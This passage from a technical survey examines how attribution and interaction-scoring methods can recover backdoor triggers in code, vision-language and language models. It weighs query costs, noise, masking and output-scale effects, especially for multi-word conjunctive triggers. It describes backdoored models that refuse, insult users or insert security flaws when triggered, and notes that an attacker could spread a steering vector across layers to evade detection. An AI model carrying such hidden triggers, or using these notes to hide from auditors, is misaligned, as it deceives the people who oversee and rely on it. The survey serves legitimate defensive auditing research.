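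OSeqL identified the trigger in more than 90% of poisoned inputs for every model and in 100% for three of them. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of triggers found with the share of alarms that are correct, was 77.5%. If OSeqL finds nearly every trigger, this score implies that only about 63% of its alarms are correct. False alarms can occur because removing an ordinary line can also reverse the model's answer, and Hussain and colleagues mention curly braces as one source. They expect a person to check each reported line, for example by seeing whether the rest of the program uses it.

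The OSeqL examples use single-line triggers. If a trigger needed two lines, removing either one would reverse the model's answer, so both might stand out, but OSeqL would report only one. Removing that line would disable the trigger in that input, but the user would know only half of the trigger.

### Finding the trigger word in a vision-language model

The strongest result comes from *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026). Its backdoors are extra code in the model. When the code detects the trigger in the text, it adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state. In one experiment, the word "image" made Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, refuse harmless requests.

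A detector trained on only clean inputs to recognise unusual changes between the model's layers flagged all 500 triggered prompts and 2.6% of clean ones. Attribution was then used to find which word had caused each alarm. The trigger word ranked first in 499 of the 500 cases, and removing the top-ranked word ended the alarm in 491.

In a second experiment with BLIP, which matches text with images, the trigger was a Cyrillic "о" that looked like the Latin letter. Attribution ranked the word containing it first in 1,410 of 1,500 cases, or 94%. Removing or correcting the word ended the alarm in 1,318. Attribution is useful to an auditor here because a person reading the prompt wouldn't see the difference.

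Each trigger was a single token or character, so neither was conjunctive. The attribution explained the detector's anomaly score, not the model's answer. To use this method, an auditor needs clean examples for training the detector and access to the model's internal states. Briglia and colleagues warn that an attacker could make the anomaly harder to detect by spreading the added vector over several layers.

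In principle, the approach could also work for a conjunction. If the trigger required two words, deleting either would prevent the unusual change in the model's state, so both words should rank highly.

### Looking for odd maps on clean images

An auditor without a triggered input can still compute attribution maps for clean inputs and look for signs of tampering. TrojanZoo includes tools for comparing attribution maps and also tests a defence of this kind, NeuronInspect, which measures features of each class's maps and checks whether one class looks unusual.

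Pang and colleagues tested NeuronInspect on eight attacks against image classifiers, none of which needed separate parts to occur together. They used an anomaly score in which values above 2 indicate a likely backdoor. NeuronInspect's average scores ranged from 0.41 to 1.28, below the cut-off for every attack, while Neural Cleanse scored above 2 for six of the eight. NeuronInspect took 46 seconds, compared with about 30 minutes for Neural Cleanse.

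An attribution map for a clean image can't show the trigger because the image doesn't contain it, and the same limit applies to a value function on a clean prompt. The map can reveal the backdoor only if planting it also changed how the model treats ordinary images. An attacker can also train a model to produce misleading maps while barely changing its predictions.

### Why did some methods work?

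The tests differ in what the attribution method had to rank.

| Test | Units ranked | Conjunctive trigger? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Pixels | Partly: half of the backdoors also needed a certain image class | Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector |
| Yang and colleagues | Pixels | No | Fine-grained maps generally beat coarse ones |
| Kumari and colleagues | Pixels | Yes, in one experiment | Xplain looked best, but without a numerical score |
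| Hussain and colleagues | Lines of code | No in the examples | Correct line found in over 90% of poisoned inputs |
| Briglia and colleagues | Words or tokens | No | Trigger ranked first in 99.8% and 94% of cases |

NeuronInspect is not in the table because it inspects models without a triggered input.

The size of the units probably explains much of the difference. In the text experiments, one unit could contain the whole trigger, so deleting it stopped the backdoor. A pasted picture in Casper and colleagues' test contained 4,096 pixels. Changing any one of them may barely affect the model's answer, even if the whole picture determines it. Occlusion avoids this problem by covering many pixels at once.

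The attribution method matters too. Occlusion and line deletion change the input enough to stop a backdoor. A gradient measures the effect of a very small change, which can be close to zero when the model is already confident in the attacker's class. This saturation is a plausible reason for some failures, but none of these tests isolates its effect. Integrated gradients partly address it by also measuring gradients at other points between the baseline and the input. Xplain changes the noise and the baseline together, so its results don't show which change helped.

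Trigger size alone doesn't explain the results. Integrated gradients did poorly on patches covering 8% of the image but highlighted a single patch covering less than 1% in Kumari and colleagues' examples. Those studies used different models and success criteria, so the comparison doesn't show that smaller triggers are easier to find either. The evidence on visibility is better, and BackX found no benefit from making the trigger clearer.

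These experiments provide the least evidence about the number of parts in a trigger, which is the property that matters most for conjunctive triggers. A useful test could measure trigger recall separately for each patch in Kumari and colleagues' two-patch model. Running the same methods on images with only one patch would show whether the methods still highlight that patch when the backdoor doesn't fire. To tell whether a method had identified a conjunction, the test would also need a second model in which the two patches had the same Shapley values but worked independently.

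## How many model queries does a high-order interaction take?

If an auditor already knows which $k$ words to test, measuring their joint effect takes $2^k$ queries, where a query is one run of the model on a masked prompt. For ten words, that is 1,024. Finding the right ten words among hundreds is harder, because exact methods can need $2^n$ queries for a prompt of $n$ words. Newer methods look for only the largest interactions and need thousands or tens of thousands of queries for prompts of several hundred words, but they work best for interactions of up to about five features. They are poorly suited to a strict ten-word conjunction because they mask about half of the words at a time, which leaves the whole trigger in place in only about one query in 1,024.

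### Exact scores

The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices give some weight to the model's output on every masked version of the prompt. A black-box model could return anything on a version that the auditor hasn't tried, so an exact score for an $n$-word prompt provably takes all $2^n$ queries. For a 100-word prompt, that is about $10^{30}$ queries.

Kolpaczki and colleagues also cite a proof that computing the Shapley value is NP-hard. Such a proof applies to games with a short description that an algorithm can take as input. It rules out a fast algorithm only if P ≠ NP, the standard assumption that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

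An auditor who knows the model's internal structure may be able to avoid the $2^n$ queries. Barceló, Cominetti and Morgado (2025), in *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?*, studied indices whose weights depend only on the sizes of the sets, which include the Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices. They remove a feature by replacing it with random values and averaging the outputs, and they assume that features are independent. They prove that a polynomial-time method for computing the model's average output gives one for computing such an index, and vice versa. Going from the index to the average requires the index to give some weight to the case where all other features are removed, as the Shapley and Banzhaf indices do.

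The running example, where the backdoor needs a, b and c, shows why averages are enough. If we keep each word with probability $q$, the average output is $q^3$. For any value function, this average is a polynomial in $q$ whose coefficients depend on the total output over all subsets of each size, so averages at enough different values of $q$ determine those totals. To get the score of a particular set of $m$ features, Barceló and colleagues vary one probability for the features in the set and another for the rest. This takes $(n-m+1)(m+1)$ averages, or 297 for a pair in a 100-word prompt. The Banzhaf interaction index needs only $2^m$ averages, or four for a pair.

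These averages are easy to compute for linear regression, decision trees and some kinds of logical circuit. Computing them is #P-hard for logistic regression and for monotone DNF formulas, which list alternatives such as "a and b, or c and d". A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Here too, no polynomial-time algorithm exists if P ≠ NP.

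The two-pairs trigger from the earlier section is a monotone DNF formula. The average for such a formula is hard to compute when it has many overlapping alternatives. Long alternatives alone don't make it hard, since the average for a single conjunction of $k$ words is $q^k$. Barceló and colleagues also point out an index that is easy to compute even when the averages are hard. It puts all its weight on the case where every other feature is present, so it is a version of the single-word deletion test.

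### Replacing the model with a tensor network

Large language models aren't in any of these tractable classes, but an auditor can fit a simpler surrogate to the model's outputs on masked inputs and compute the surrogate's scores exactly. One option is a tensor network, which represents the table of $2^n$ outputs as a product of many small, linked arrays. The size of each link, called its bond dimension, limits how much one part of the table can depend on another.

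*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) computes Shapley interactions of order $k$ from a network of this kind with $2^k(n-k+1)$ evaluations of the surrogate. These evaluations take little compute and don't use the original model. The surrogate's accuracy matters more as the order rises. If its output is off by at most $\varepsilon$ on every masked input, a Shapley value is off by at most $2\varepsilon$, a pair score by $4\varepsilon$ and a score of order $k$ by $2^k\varepsilon$, which is $1{,}024\varepsilon$ at order 10.

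Their experiments show the same problem at much lower orders. They trained small neural networks on standard datasets with eight to ten features and fitted each surrogate using about 250 queries. On the Diabetes dataset, they measured the cosine similarity between the surrogate's scores and the exact ones, where 1 means the two lists are proportional.

| Order of interaction | Tensor network | KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 queries |
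|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.637 | 0.633 |
| 3 | 0.143 | 0.175 |

KernelSHAP-IQ estimates the scores by regression on sampled inputs. Neither method recovered the third-order scores well, although 1,000 queries is almost enough to run the model on every subset of ten features. The tensor network was much faster, at about 5 milliseconds per input for third-order scores, or 70 milliseconds including fitting time. In another test, Heidari and colleagues used an artificial model that a tensor network could represent exactly. A surrogate with bond dimension 3 matched the model's single-feature scores with an R squared of 0.96, but its third-order scores with only 0.74. With bond dimension 5, both R squared values were at least 0.99.

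For molecules, Heidari and Rabusseau arrange the arrays in the pattern of the molecule's atoms and bonds. With as few as 50 queries, their Shapley values had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact ones. This works if distant atoms have little influence on each other's effects. Words in a conjunctive trigger can be far apart, and a prompt doesn't come with a graph showing which words are connected.

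The shape of the network also determines whether exact calculation is feasible. *Interaction Tensor SHAP* (Hasegawa and Okada, 2025) shows that computing the Shapley-Taylor index is #P-hard for tensor networks of arbitrary shape. For a tensor train, in which the arrays form a single chain, each score is easy to compute, and many processors can share the work efficiently. But the arrays in a tensor train may have to grow exponentially with the number of features to represent a given model. Hasegawa and Okada also note that, under any representation, listing every interaction of order $k$ takes time proportional to their number. A prompt of 1,000 words has about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ sets of ten words.

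A tensor network can represent a strict conjunction with a bond dimension of only 1, because the value function is a product with one factor per word. The surrogate still has to learn which words are in the product, so its training data must include masked prompts on which the backdoor fires.

### Noise

A dividend of order $k$ adds and subtracts $2^k$ outputs. If each output has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the dividend's error has a standard deviation of $2^{k/2}\sigma$. That is about $6\sigma$ for five words and $32\sigma$ for ten.

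Suppose the auditor samples one reply for each subset of a ten-word trigger and records whether the backdoor fired. Suppose it always fires on the whole trigger and fires on 1% of partial triggers, as the best composite backdoors did. The 1,023 partial triggers then produce about ten false activations, some of which count as +1 and some as −1. The dividend's standard deviation is about 3.2, more than three times the true effect. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.1 would take about 1,000 replies per subset, or a million in total. In general, the number of replies needed for a fixed accuracy on a $k$-word trigger grows as $4^k$, because the number of subsets and the number of replies needed per subset both grow as $2^k$.

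The auditor can avoid this sampling error by reading the probability of the backdoor behaviour directly from the model. But masking also changes the output in small, irregular ways unrelated to the trigger, and these changes can add up in the same way.

Kang and colleagues say they estimate Fourier coefficients instead of dividends because of noise. They report that an earlier algorithm, which looked for large dividends directly, failed in practice because the calculation amplified noise. A Fourier coefficient is an average of outputs, so calculating it doesn't amplify small errors.

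For a strict conjunction, however, the coefficients are also small. Averaging over the 1,024 subsets of ten trigger words reduces the error to $\sigma/32$, but each coefficient is only 1/1,024. The relative error is therefore $32\sigma$, the same as for the dividend. Fourier coefficients help more with low-order interactions, which are larger relative to the noise.

### Sampling the indices

When exact scores take too much computation, the traditional approach is to estimate them from random samples. *Calculating the interaction index of a fuzzy measure* (Gutiérrez, Castro and colleagues, 2022) estimates the Shapley interaction index from random orderings of the players. Whenever two players are next to each other in an ordering, the method computes the pair's discrete derivative given all the players before them. The average of these derivatives is an unbiased estimate of the pair's score.

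Each ordering updates only the $n-1$ pairs of neighbours. In a 100-word prompt, a given pair is adjacent in only 2% of orderings. If the trigger is a strict conjunction of ten words, the derivative for an adjacent pair of trigger words is 1 when the other eight come earlier and 0 otherwise. The other eight come earlier in a ninth of the orderings where the pair is adjacent, so the pair's score is about 0.11. By the sample-size formula that Gutiérrez and colleagues use, estimating this score to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes about 152 orderings where the pair is adjacent. Getting that many takes about 7,600 orderings in total, or about 1.5 million queries at roughly 200 per ordering.

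More recent estimators extract more information from each query. SHAP-IQ, introduced by Fumagalli and colleagues in 2023, writes every index as a weighted sum of model outputs and estimates the sum from sampled subsets, so each output can contribute to the estimates for many sets of features. SVARM-IQ, by Kolpaczki and colleagues, reuses outputs in a similar way but also sorts them into groups called strata. For a pair {a, b}, one stratum might contain the outputs for subsets with a, without b and with exactly 12 other words. SVARM-IQ averages the outputs within each stratum and combines the averages using the weights of the chosen index. Outputs from subsets of the same size tend to be more alike, so averaging them separately reduces the error.

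Every subset belongs to one stratum for each pair, so a single query improves the estimates for all pairs. SVARM-IQ first chooses how many words to keep, with every number equally likely, and then picks a random subset of that size. There are few very small and very large subsets, so if the budget is big enough, it queries all of them instead of sampling. For a 100-word prompt, a budget of about 10,000 queries is enough to cover all the subsets that leave out one word.

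The number of strata limits the order. For interactions of order $k$, it is

$$2^k \binom{n}{k}(n-k+1).$$

A 100-word prompt has about 2 million strata for pairs and 127 million for triples. A budget of 10,000 queries would give each pair stratum about 25 outputs on average. For sets of ten, even a 20-word prompt has 2.1 billion strata but only about a million subsets, so it would be simpler to run the model on every subset.

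Kang and colleagues report that SHAP-IQ's tests used datasets with at most 20 features. They also used SVARM-IQ to estimate Shapley-Taylor scores for film reviews. For reviews of 16 to 31 words, the third-order scores had an average faithfulness of −711, where always predicting the average output would give 0. Faith-Shap reached 0.95 at the same order. Part of the gap arises because Shapley-Taylor isn't designed to predict masked outputs, but a value this low suggests that the estimates were also very inaccurate. On the two question-answering datasets, the Shapley-Taylor calculation didn't finish within 30 minutes.

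### SPEX: masks from an error-correcting code

All of these estimators compute a score for every set up to the chosen order. SPEX (Kang et al.) avoids this by assuming that only a few Fourier coefficients are large and designing its masks to find them.

The method starts with 256 masks generated from a random pattern. A Fourier transform of the model's 256 outputs gives 256 numbers, or buckets. Each bucket sums the coefficients of many different sets. If few coefficients are large, some buckets will contain only one large coefficient.

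To find which set that coefficient belongs to, SPEX then repeats the 256 queries with certain words flipped, so that kept words become masked and masked words become kept. A coefficient changes sign if its set contains an odd number of the flipped words. After several repetitions with different flips, the sequence of signs identifies the set. Kang and colleagues choose the flips from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. Other coefficients in the bucket act as noise and may reverse some signs, but the code can correct a limited number of these errors.

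After SPEX identifies a coefficient, it estimates the coefficient's size and subtracts it from the other buckets that contain it. This may leave a different coefficient alone in one of those buckets, so SPEX repeats the process. The experiments use three independent random patterns, which gives each coefficient three chances to be alone in a bucket.

Kang and colleagues set the code to correct up to five errors. The basic version of the decoder is guaranteed to recover a set only if the number of words in the set plus the number of wrong signs is at most five. They chose five because most of the large coefficients they saw involved fewer than five features. A higher limit requires more repetitions.

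For a prompt of 93 to 215 words, SPEX repeats the 256 queries 41 times for each of the three patterns, or 31,488 queries in total. For 974 to 1,992 words, the total is 43,008, so the number of queries grows slowly with prompt length. The next table compares SPEX with the better of two single-feature methods, LIME and Banzhaf values. Faithfulness is the average R squared on 10,000 random masks per prompt.

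| Task | Length of input | SPEX | Single-feature scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 32–63 words | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA (questions about several articles) | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP (questions about a paragraph) | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 |

SPEX also scored 1.00 on reviews of 8 to 15 words, but for most of these lengths it used more queries than the review has subsets of words.

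Much of the gain over single-feature scores comes from pairs. On reviews of 32 to 63 words, Faith-Banzhaf at order 2 scored 0.90, close to SPEX's 0.93. On HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, it scored 0.59, slightly above SPEX's 0.57. Higher orders mattered more for the shortest HotpotQA inputs, where Faith-Banzhaf rose from 0.63 at order 2 to 0.84 at order 4.

SPEX did find some interactions above order 2. In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, its largest third-order interaction consisted of exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. In a modified trolley problem, where the trolley is moving away from the people on the track, GPT-4o mini chose the wrong answer 92% of the time. SPEX found a fourth-order interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" that pushed the model towards that answer. Kang and colleagues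 suggest that the model was reacting to the wording of the original puzzle.

### ProxySPEX: boosted trees

Running a large model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reached the same faithfulness with about a tenth as many queries. It masks each word with probability 1/2, runs the model on the masked prompts and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the model's outputs. Boosting adds small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. ProxySPEX then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, without querying the model again, and keeps only the largest.

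The number of queries is $\alpha\, n \log_2 n$, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8 in the experiments. For a 100-word prompt, $\alpha = 8$ gives about 5,300 queries. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a linear model on average. It was also about three times as fast as SPEX for film reviews and five times as fast for matching images with captions, though these time savings were smaller than the reduction in queries.

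ProxySPEX relies on what Butler and colleagues call hierarchy: sets with large coefficients usually have subsets with large coefficients. A decision tree chooses one feature at a time, so it finds a combination more easily if some of its subsets already help predict the output. To test for hierarchy, they ran SPEX on 20 examples from each of two tasks until its faithfulness exceeded 0.9. For each set with one of the largest coefficients, they checked whether the subsets formed by removing a single feature also had one of the largest coefficients. On average, more than 80% did.

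They also built an artificial function without this pattern, the sum of ten parity functions of five features each. Boosted trees did poorly on it because no set of fewer than five features helps predict the output. An XOR trigger with several words would cause the same problem.

### Is the sparsity real?

Studies fairly consistently find that a few interactions explain most of a model's output. Ren and colleagues' networks usually needed only 10 to 100 dividends. SPEX used an average of 370 Fourier coefficients for the shortest film reviews and 82 for the longest. Butler and colleagues found that for film reviews and image captions, about 200 coefficients were as faithful as the complete set from the boosted trees.

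However, as the number of coefficients dropped from 370 to 82, SPEX's faithfulness also fell from 1.00 to 0.71, so it may have missed many smaller effects. The drop therefore doesn't show that models treat long reviews more simply. The evidence for hierarchy has a similar weakness, since the coefficients came from SPEX, which can't reliably find isolated high-order interactions. These tests also used small models on ordinary tasks, and none had a planted backdoor.

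Sparsity also depends on whether we count dividends or Fourier coefficients. A strict conjunction has only one nonzero dividend, but for a trigger $K$ of $k$ words, the Fourier coefficients are

$$F(S) = \frac{(-1)^{|S|}}{2^k} \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq K,$$

and zero for all other sets. A ten-word trigger therefore has 1,024 coefficients of size 1/1,024. The conjunction is perfectly hierarchical, because every subset of the trigger has a coefficient of the same size. So it isn't the kind of function on which Butler and colleagues saw boosted trees fail. The difficulty is that each coefficient is so small.

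At its usual setting, SPEX could not isolate these coefficients. Its random pattern distributes the 1,024 subsets of a ten-word trigger evenly over at most 256 buckets, so each bucket it uses gets at least four coefficients of equal size. A five-word trigger has only 32 coefficients, and a random pattern puts them all in separate buckets about 88% of the time. With three patterns, at least one almost always succeeds. Using 4,096 buckets would usually separate the coefficients of a ten-word trigger too, but would take about 500,000 queries for a 100-word prompt.

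Because the 1,024 coefficients are equal, ProxySPEX would explain only about a fifth of the variation that the backdoor causes if it kept 200 of them. Keeping 200 would be enough for a seven-word trigger, which has 128 coefficients.

### What Kushilevitz-Mansour search guarantees

A search method that Kushilevitz and Mansour published in 1991 finds, with high probability, every Fourier coefficient of size at least $\theta$, a threshold the user chooses. The number of queries it needs is polynomial in $n$ and $1/\theta$. The method doesn't assume sparsity or hierarchy and has no fixed limit on the order.

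The method groups the sets of words by which of the first few words they contain. It estimates the sum of the squared coefficients in each group, discards groups whose sum is below about $\theta^2$, and splits each remaining group by whether its sets contain the next word. If the output is always between 0 and 1, the squares of all the coefficients add up to at most 1. At most about $1/\theta^2$ groups can therefore remain at each step, so the search doesn't grow exponentially with the length of the prompt.

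This guarantee is excellent for a parity trigger of ten words, because one coefficient has size 1/2 and the threshold $\theta$ can be high. For a strict conjunction of ten words, $\theta$ must be 1/1,024 or lower. The standard analysis calls for about $1/\theta^4$ queries to estimate each group's sum, which is about a trillion here. A function that is almost always zero may need fewer queries than this worst-case figure, but the guarantee is still polynomial in $2^k$ rather than in $k$.

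Kushilevitz and Mansour also proved that their method can learn small decision trees to any chosen average accuracy. A conjunction of ten words is a very small tree. But if the auditor masks half the words at random, always predicting that the backdoor won't fire is correct on 1,023 out of 1,024 prompts. The guarantee therefore ensures that the method learns something about the trigger only if the auditor sets the allowed error below 1 in 1,024, which takes correspondingly more queries.

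### How often does the trigger survive masking?

If a method keeps each word independently with probability $q$, a sample contains all $k$ words of a trigger with probability $q^k$. If it instead makes every subset size equally likely, the probability is $1/(k+1)$, regardless of prompt length. SVARM-IQ samples this way before it starts evaluating every subset of the smallest and largest sizes.

| Words in the trigger | Each word kept 50% of the time | Every subset size equally likely | Each word kept 90% of the time |
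|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Faith-Shap's weights favour very small and very large subsets even more. Sampling subset sizes in proportion to those weights would keep all ten words of a trigger in a 100-word prompt about 23% of the time.

ProxySPEX keeps each word half of the time. Of its 5,300 queries for a 100-word prompt, about 660 would contain a three-word trigger, but only about five would contain a ten-word trigger. If nothing else fires the backdoor, those five queries narrow down the trigger, because all ten trigger words appear in every one of them and only about three of the other 90 words do. But boosted trees choose splits that reduce the average error, not splits that identify the words shared by all the firing prompts. Keeping a particular trigger word raises the average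 output only from 0 to 1/512, and ordinary variation in the model's score could easily hide such a small difference.

Faithfulness may not reveal the failure. Suppose masking makes the score vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 for reasons unrelated to the trigger, and the full ten-word trigger raises it by 1. An explanation that predicted all the other variation but missed the trigger would still have an R squared of about 0.91. Butler and colleagues measured faithfulness on 1,000 random masks per input, and 1,000 such masks have a 38% chance of never including the whole trigger.

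Long triggers take fewer queries to find if each query keeps more of the words. If the backdoor fires on a masked prompt, none of the masked words was necessary, so the auditor can rule them out. With a strict ten-word trigger in a 100-word prompt, about 15,300 queries are enough to rule out all 90 other words with 95% probability if each query keeps half of the words. That falls to about 990 if every subset size is equally likely, and to about 210 if each query keeps 90% of the words. The best share to keep for a $k$-word trigger is $k/(k+1)$, or 91% for ten words. These figures assume that the output has no noise. Under the same assumption, deleting one word at a time takes only 100 queries.

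Random masks do better than single deletions on the two-pairs trigger, where no single deletion has any effect. If each query keeps 90% of the words, about 36 out of 1,000 queries fail to fire the backdoor, and each of these is missing at least one word from each pair. Keeping half of the words would be better here because the backdoor would fire on 44% of the queries, so the auditor would see many examples of both outcomes.

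The boosted trees in ProxySPEX could learn from masks that keep 90% of the words, although Butler and colleagues tested only uniform masks. SPEX can't switch to different masks as easily, because its decoder depends on their exact pattern. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger's length can use a range of masking rates, for example by sampling every subset size equally often.

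## How do masking, output scale and feature grouping change the scores?

An interaction score describes a game that the auditor partly designs by choosing how to mask a word, how to turn the model's output into a number and what counts as one player. Any of these choices can create an interaction, hide one or reverse its sign, even though the model stays the same. Ordinary language also produces many interactions unrelated to backdoors. A high score is therefore only a reason to test a set of words further.

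### Probability or log-odds

Suppose the log-odds that a model misbehaves start at −6, and two features each add 4. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$, so they are negative when $p$ is below one half.

| Features present | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −6 | 0.0025 |
| Either one | −2 | 0.1192 |
| Both | 2 | 0.8808 |

In log-odds, the interaction is $2 + 2 + 2 - 6 = 0$, because the effects simply add. In probability, it is

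$$0.8808 - 0.1192 - 0.1192 + 0.0025 \approx 0.64.$$

An auditor who works with probabilities would see a strong conjunction, but it comes entirely from the curve that converts log-odds to probabilities. That curve is nearly flat where the probability is close to 0 and steep in the middle. If the log-odds start at −2 instead, the curve flattens as the probability nears 1, and the interaction is −0.64, which looks like an OR. If they start at −4, the interaction is zero in both probabilities and log-odds.

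Statisticians know that changing the output scale can create or remove interactions. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) notes that a treatment with the same effect on every patient's log-odds has different effects on their risks. *BELIEF in Dependence* (2022) shows that converting log-odds to probabilities can itself create interactions between inputs that were additive. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) gives a simple example of removing an interaction, in which the logarithm turns a product into a sum, $\log(X_1X_2) = \log X_1 + \log X_2$.

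A strict conjunction survives any such change of scale. If one trigger word alone leaves the output at its starting value $v_0$, and both together raise it to $v_1$, then for any increasing function $g$ the interaction is

$$g(v_1) - g(v_0) - g(v_0) + g(v_0) = g(v_1) - g(v_0) > 0.$$

Some backdoors behave like conjunctions without being strict in this sense. If the log-odds start at −20 and each word adds 12, the backdoor fires 98% of the time with both words and about once in 3,000 prompts with one, but the interaction in log-odds is zero. The Latin trigger in Gaperon-8B may work in a similar way, since the model seems to add up the effects of the trigger's words before the output changes. Probability is therefore the better scale for testing whether the backdoor needs both words, while log-odds are better for testing whether the model combines the words in any way other than adding their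 effects.

Some published scores are computed from probabilities and others from log-probabilities or log-odds, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses log-odds for language models, while *TextGenSHAP* (2023) defines one value function with probabilities and another with log-probabilities.

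The choice of output scale also affects single-feature scores. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, used integrated gradients to rank prompt tokens for 120 questions. The ranking depended on whether the method explained a token's raw score, its probability or its log-probability, and rank correlations between the three were only 0.47 to 0.62. Single-word deletion is less sensitive because probability and log-probability always rise and fall together, so both put the deleted words in the same order.

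### What replaces a masked word?

The simplest way to remove a word is to delete it, but this also moves its neighbours together. If the trigger is the phrase "James Bond" and the prompt contains "James met Bond", deleting "met" creates the trigger. Deletion also shortens the prompt, which matters for backdoors with a length condition.

A mask token keeps the other words in place, but the model must have learned what the token means. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained to fill in masked words, so for that model the mask token does mean that the position holds no information. Most chatbots instead learned to predict the next word and have no mask token, so researchers use substitutes. *TextGenSHAP* inserts padding tokens, and *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the internal representation of the end-of-text token. A chatbot has probably seen few prompts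 with end-of-text tokens scattered through them. Such prompts are off-distribution, meaning unlike the model's training data, so its response may reflect their unfamiliar format as well as the missing words.

Even a neutral-looking replacement can change how the surrounding text is split into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) describes this problem in DNA models, where researchers mask a letter by replacing it with N. In DNABERT-2, which groups letters into tokens, the replacement also changes the token boundaries, so the score combines the effect of removing the letter with the effect of the new boundaries. An auditor can avoid this by tokenizing the prompt before masking it.

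A language model can also write the replacement text. The prompt then looks natural, but the new words have their own meanings, and the replacement model might fill the gap in "James ___" with "Bond".

A replacement that removes only part of a word's effect can make one conjunction look like seven separate effects. In the running example, suppose a substitute for a trigger word works 30% as well as the original, and that these factors multiply. The output is then 1 with all three original words, 0.3 with one replaced, 0.09 with two replaced and 0.027 with all three replaced. The dividend of the triple falls from 1 to 0.34, while each pair now has a dividend of 0.15 and each single word 0.06.

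Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, prove the general result. If a function is a single product and $m$ of its features have the wrong baseline (the value that stands for absence), the dividends can split it into as many as $2^m$ terms. Their example is

$$f = w(x_p - 2)(x_q - 3), \qquad x_p = 3,\; x_q = 4.$$

With the correct baselines, 2 and 3, the only nonzero dividend is $w$, for the pair, and each feature has a Shapley value of $w/2$. With a baseline of 1 for both features, the dividends are $2w$ for the empty set, $-4w$ for $p$, $-3w$ for $q$ and $6w$ for the pair. The Shapley values become $-w$ for $p$ and 0 for $q$.

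They therefore propose learning the baselines that give the simplest explanation. To compare baselines, they measured how much interaction remained or newly appeared after masking, where lower is better. Replacing pixels with their average value scored 0.30 on handwritten digits, the best of the four common methods, but 0.80 on small photographs, the worst. Their learned baselines scored 0.22 on the digits and 0.12 on the photographs. But the method learns baselines by reducing interactions, so it has an advantage on a test where weaker interactions give a better score. These tests used images, and there is no comparable result for choosing a baseline in a chatbot.

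An auditor who doesn't know which baseline to use can repeat the calculation with several. Real trigger words should stand out with every baseline that disables the backdoor.

### Turning a reply into a number

A classifier gives a probability for each label, but a chatbot gives text. The usual solution is to save the original reply and measure how likely the model is to produce it from each masked prompt. For a reply with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$ and a masked prompt $x_S$, the log-perplexity is

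$$-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x_S, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A low value means the reply is still likely. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the same average without the minus sign, and *DeltaTrace* uses a sum instead of an average. For a given saved reply, these scores differ only by a constant factor.

The formula computes each token's probability given the earlier tokens in the saved reply. After "I hate", the word "you" is fairly likely with or without a trigger, so most of the trigger's effect falls on the first few tokens. Averaging over a long reply can dilute that effect. Suppose one token out of 100 contains the security flaw, and masking a trigger word lowers that token's probability from 0.9 to 0.01. The average log-probability falls by only 0.045. An ordinary word would get a higher score if masking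 it lowered every token's log-probability by 0.05. *DeltaTrace* lets the user score a chosen part of the reply, which helps if the auditor knows where the harmful part is.

A more serious problem is that a backdoor can produce the same behaviour in many wordings. Suppose a triggered model always insults the user, using the saved reply 60% of the time and other insults the rest of the time. If masking an irrelevant adjective lowers the saved reply's probability to 10%, its log-probability falls by 1.8. The adjective then looks important, even though the model still insults the user every time.

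To measure the behaviour itself, the auditor has to generate new replies to each masked prompt and check whether each is an insult. As Nguyen points out, rescoring the original text and generating new text measure different things. Generating new replies takes more queries and adds sampling noise, and a classifier that checks them can make mistakes.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tested scores that compare a new reply with the original, for auditors who can't see the model's probabilities. In their survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners, more people judged explanations to be faithful when they were based on one such score, BERTScore, than when they were based on log-probabilities. But log-probabilities, when available, did better in the automated tests. These results come from summaries and question answering, where similar texts usually mean similar things. They may not carry over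 to the code backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, because a secure program and an insecure one can differ by a single line.

The auditor should also decide whether to include the model's own words as players. When Nguyen included them, they received 29% of total attribution, compared with 25% for the user's question. These scores correctly reflect what predicts the next word, but they don't identify the trigger in the prompt.

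### Which words count as one player?

Grouping words into larger players reduces the number of queries. *TokenShapley* (2025) notes that ContextCite, another attribution method, mainly scores whole sentences because scoring every token takes too much computation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues start with sentences and then divide the important ones into phrases or words.

If two trigger words are in the same group, the interaction between them disappears from the scores. In the running example, the results are:

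| Players | Nonzero dividend | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c separately | 1 for the triple | 1/3 each |
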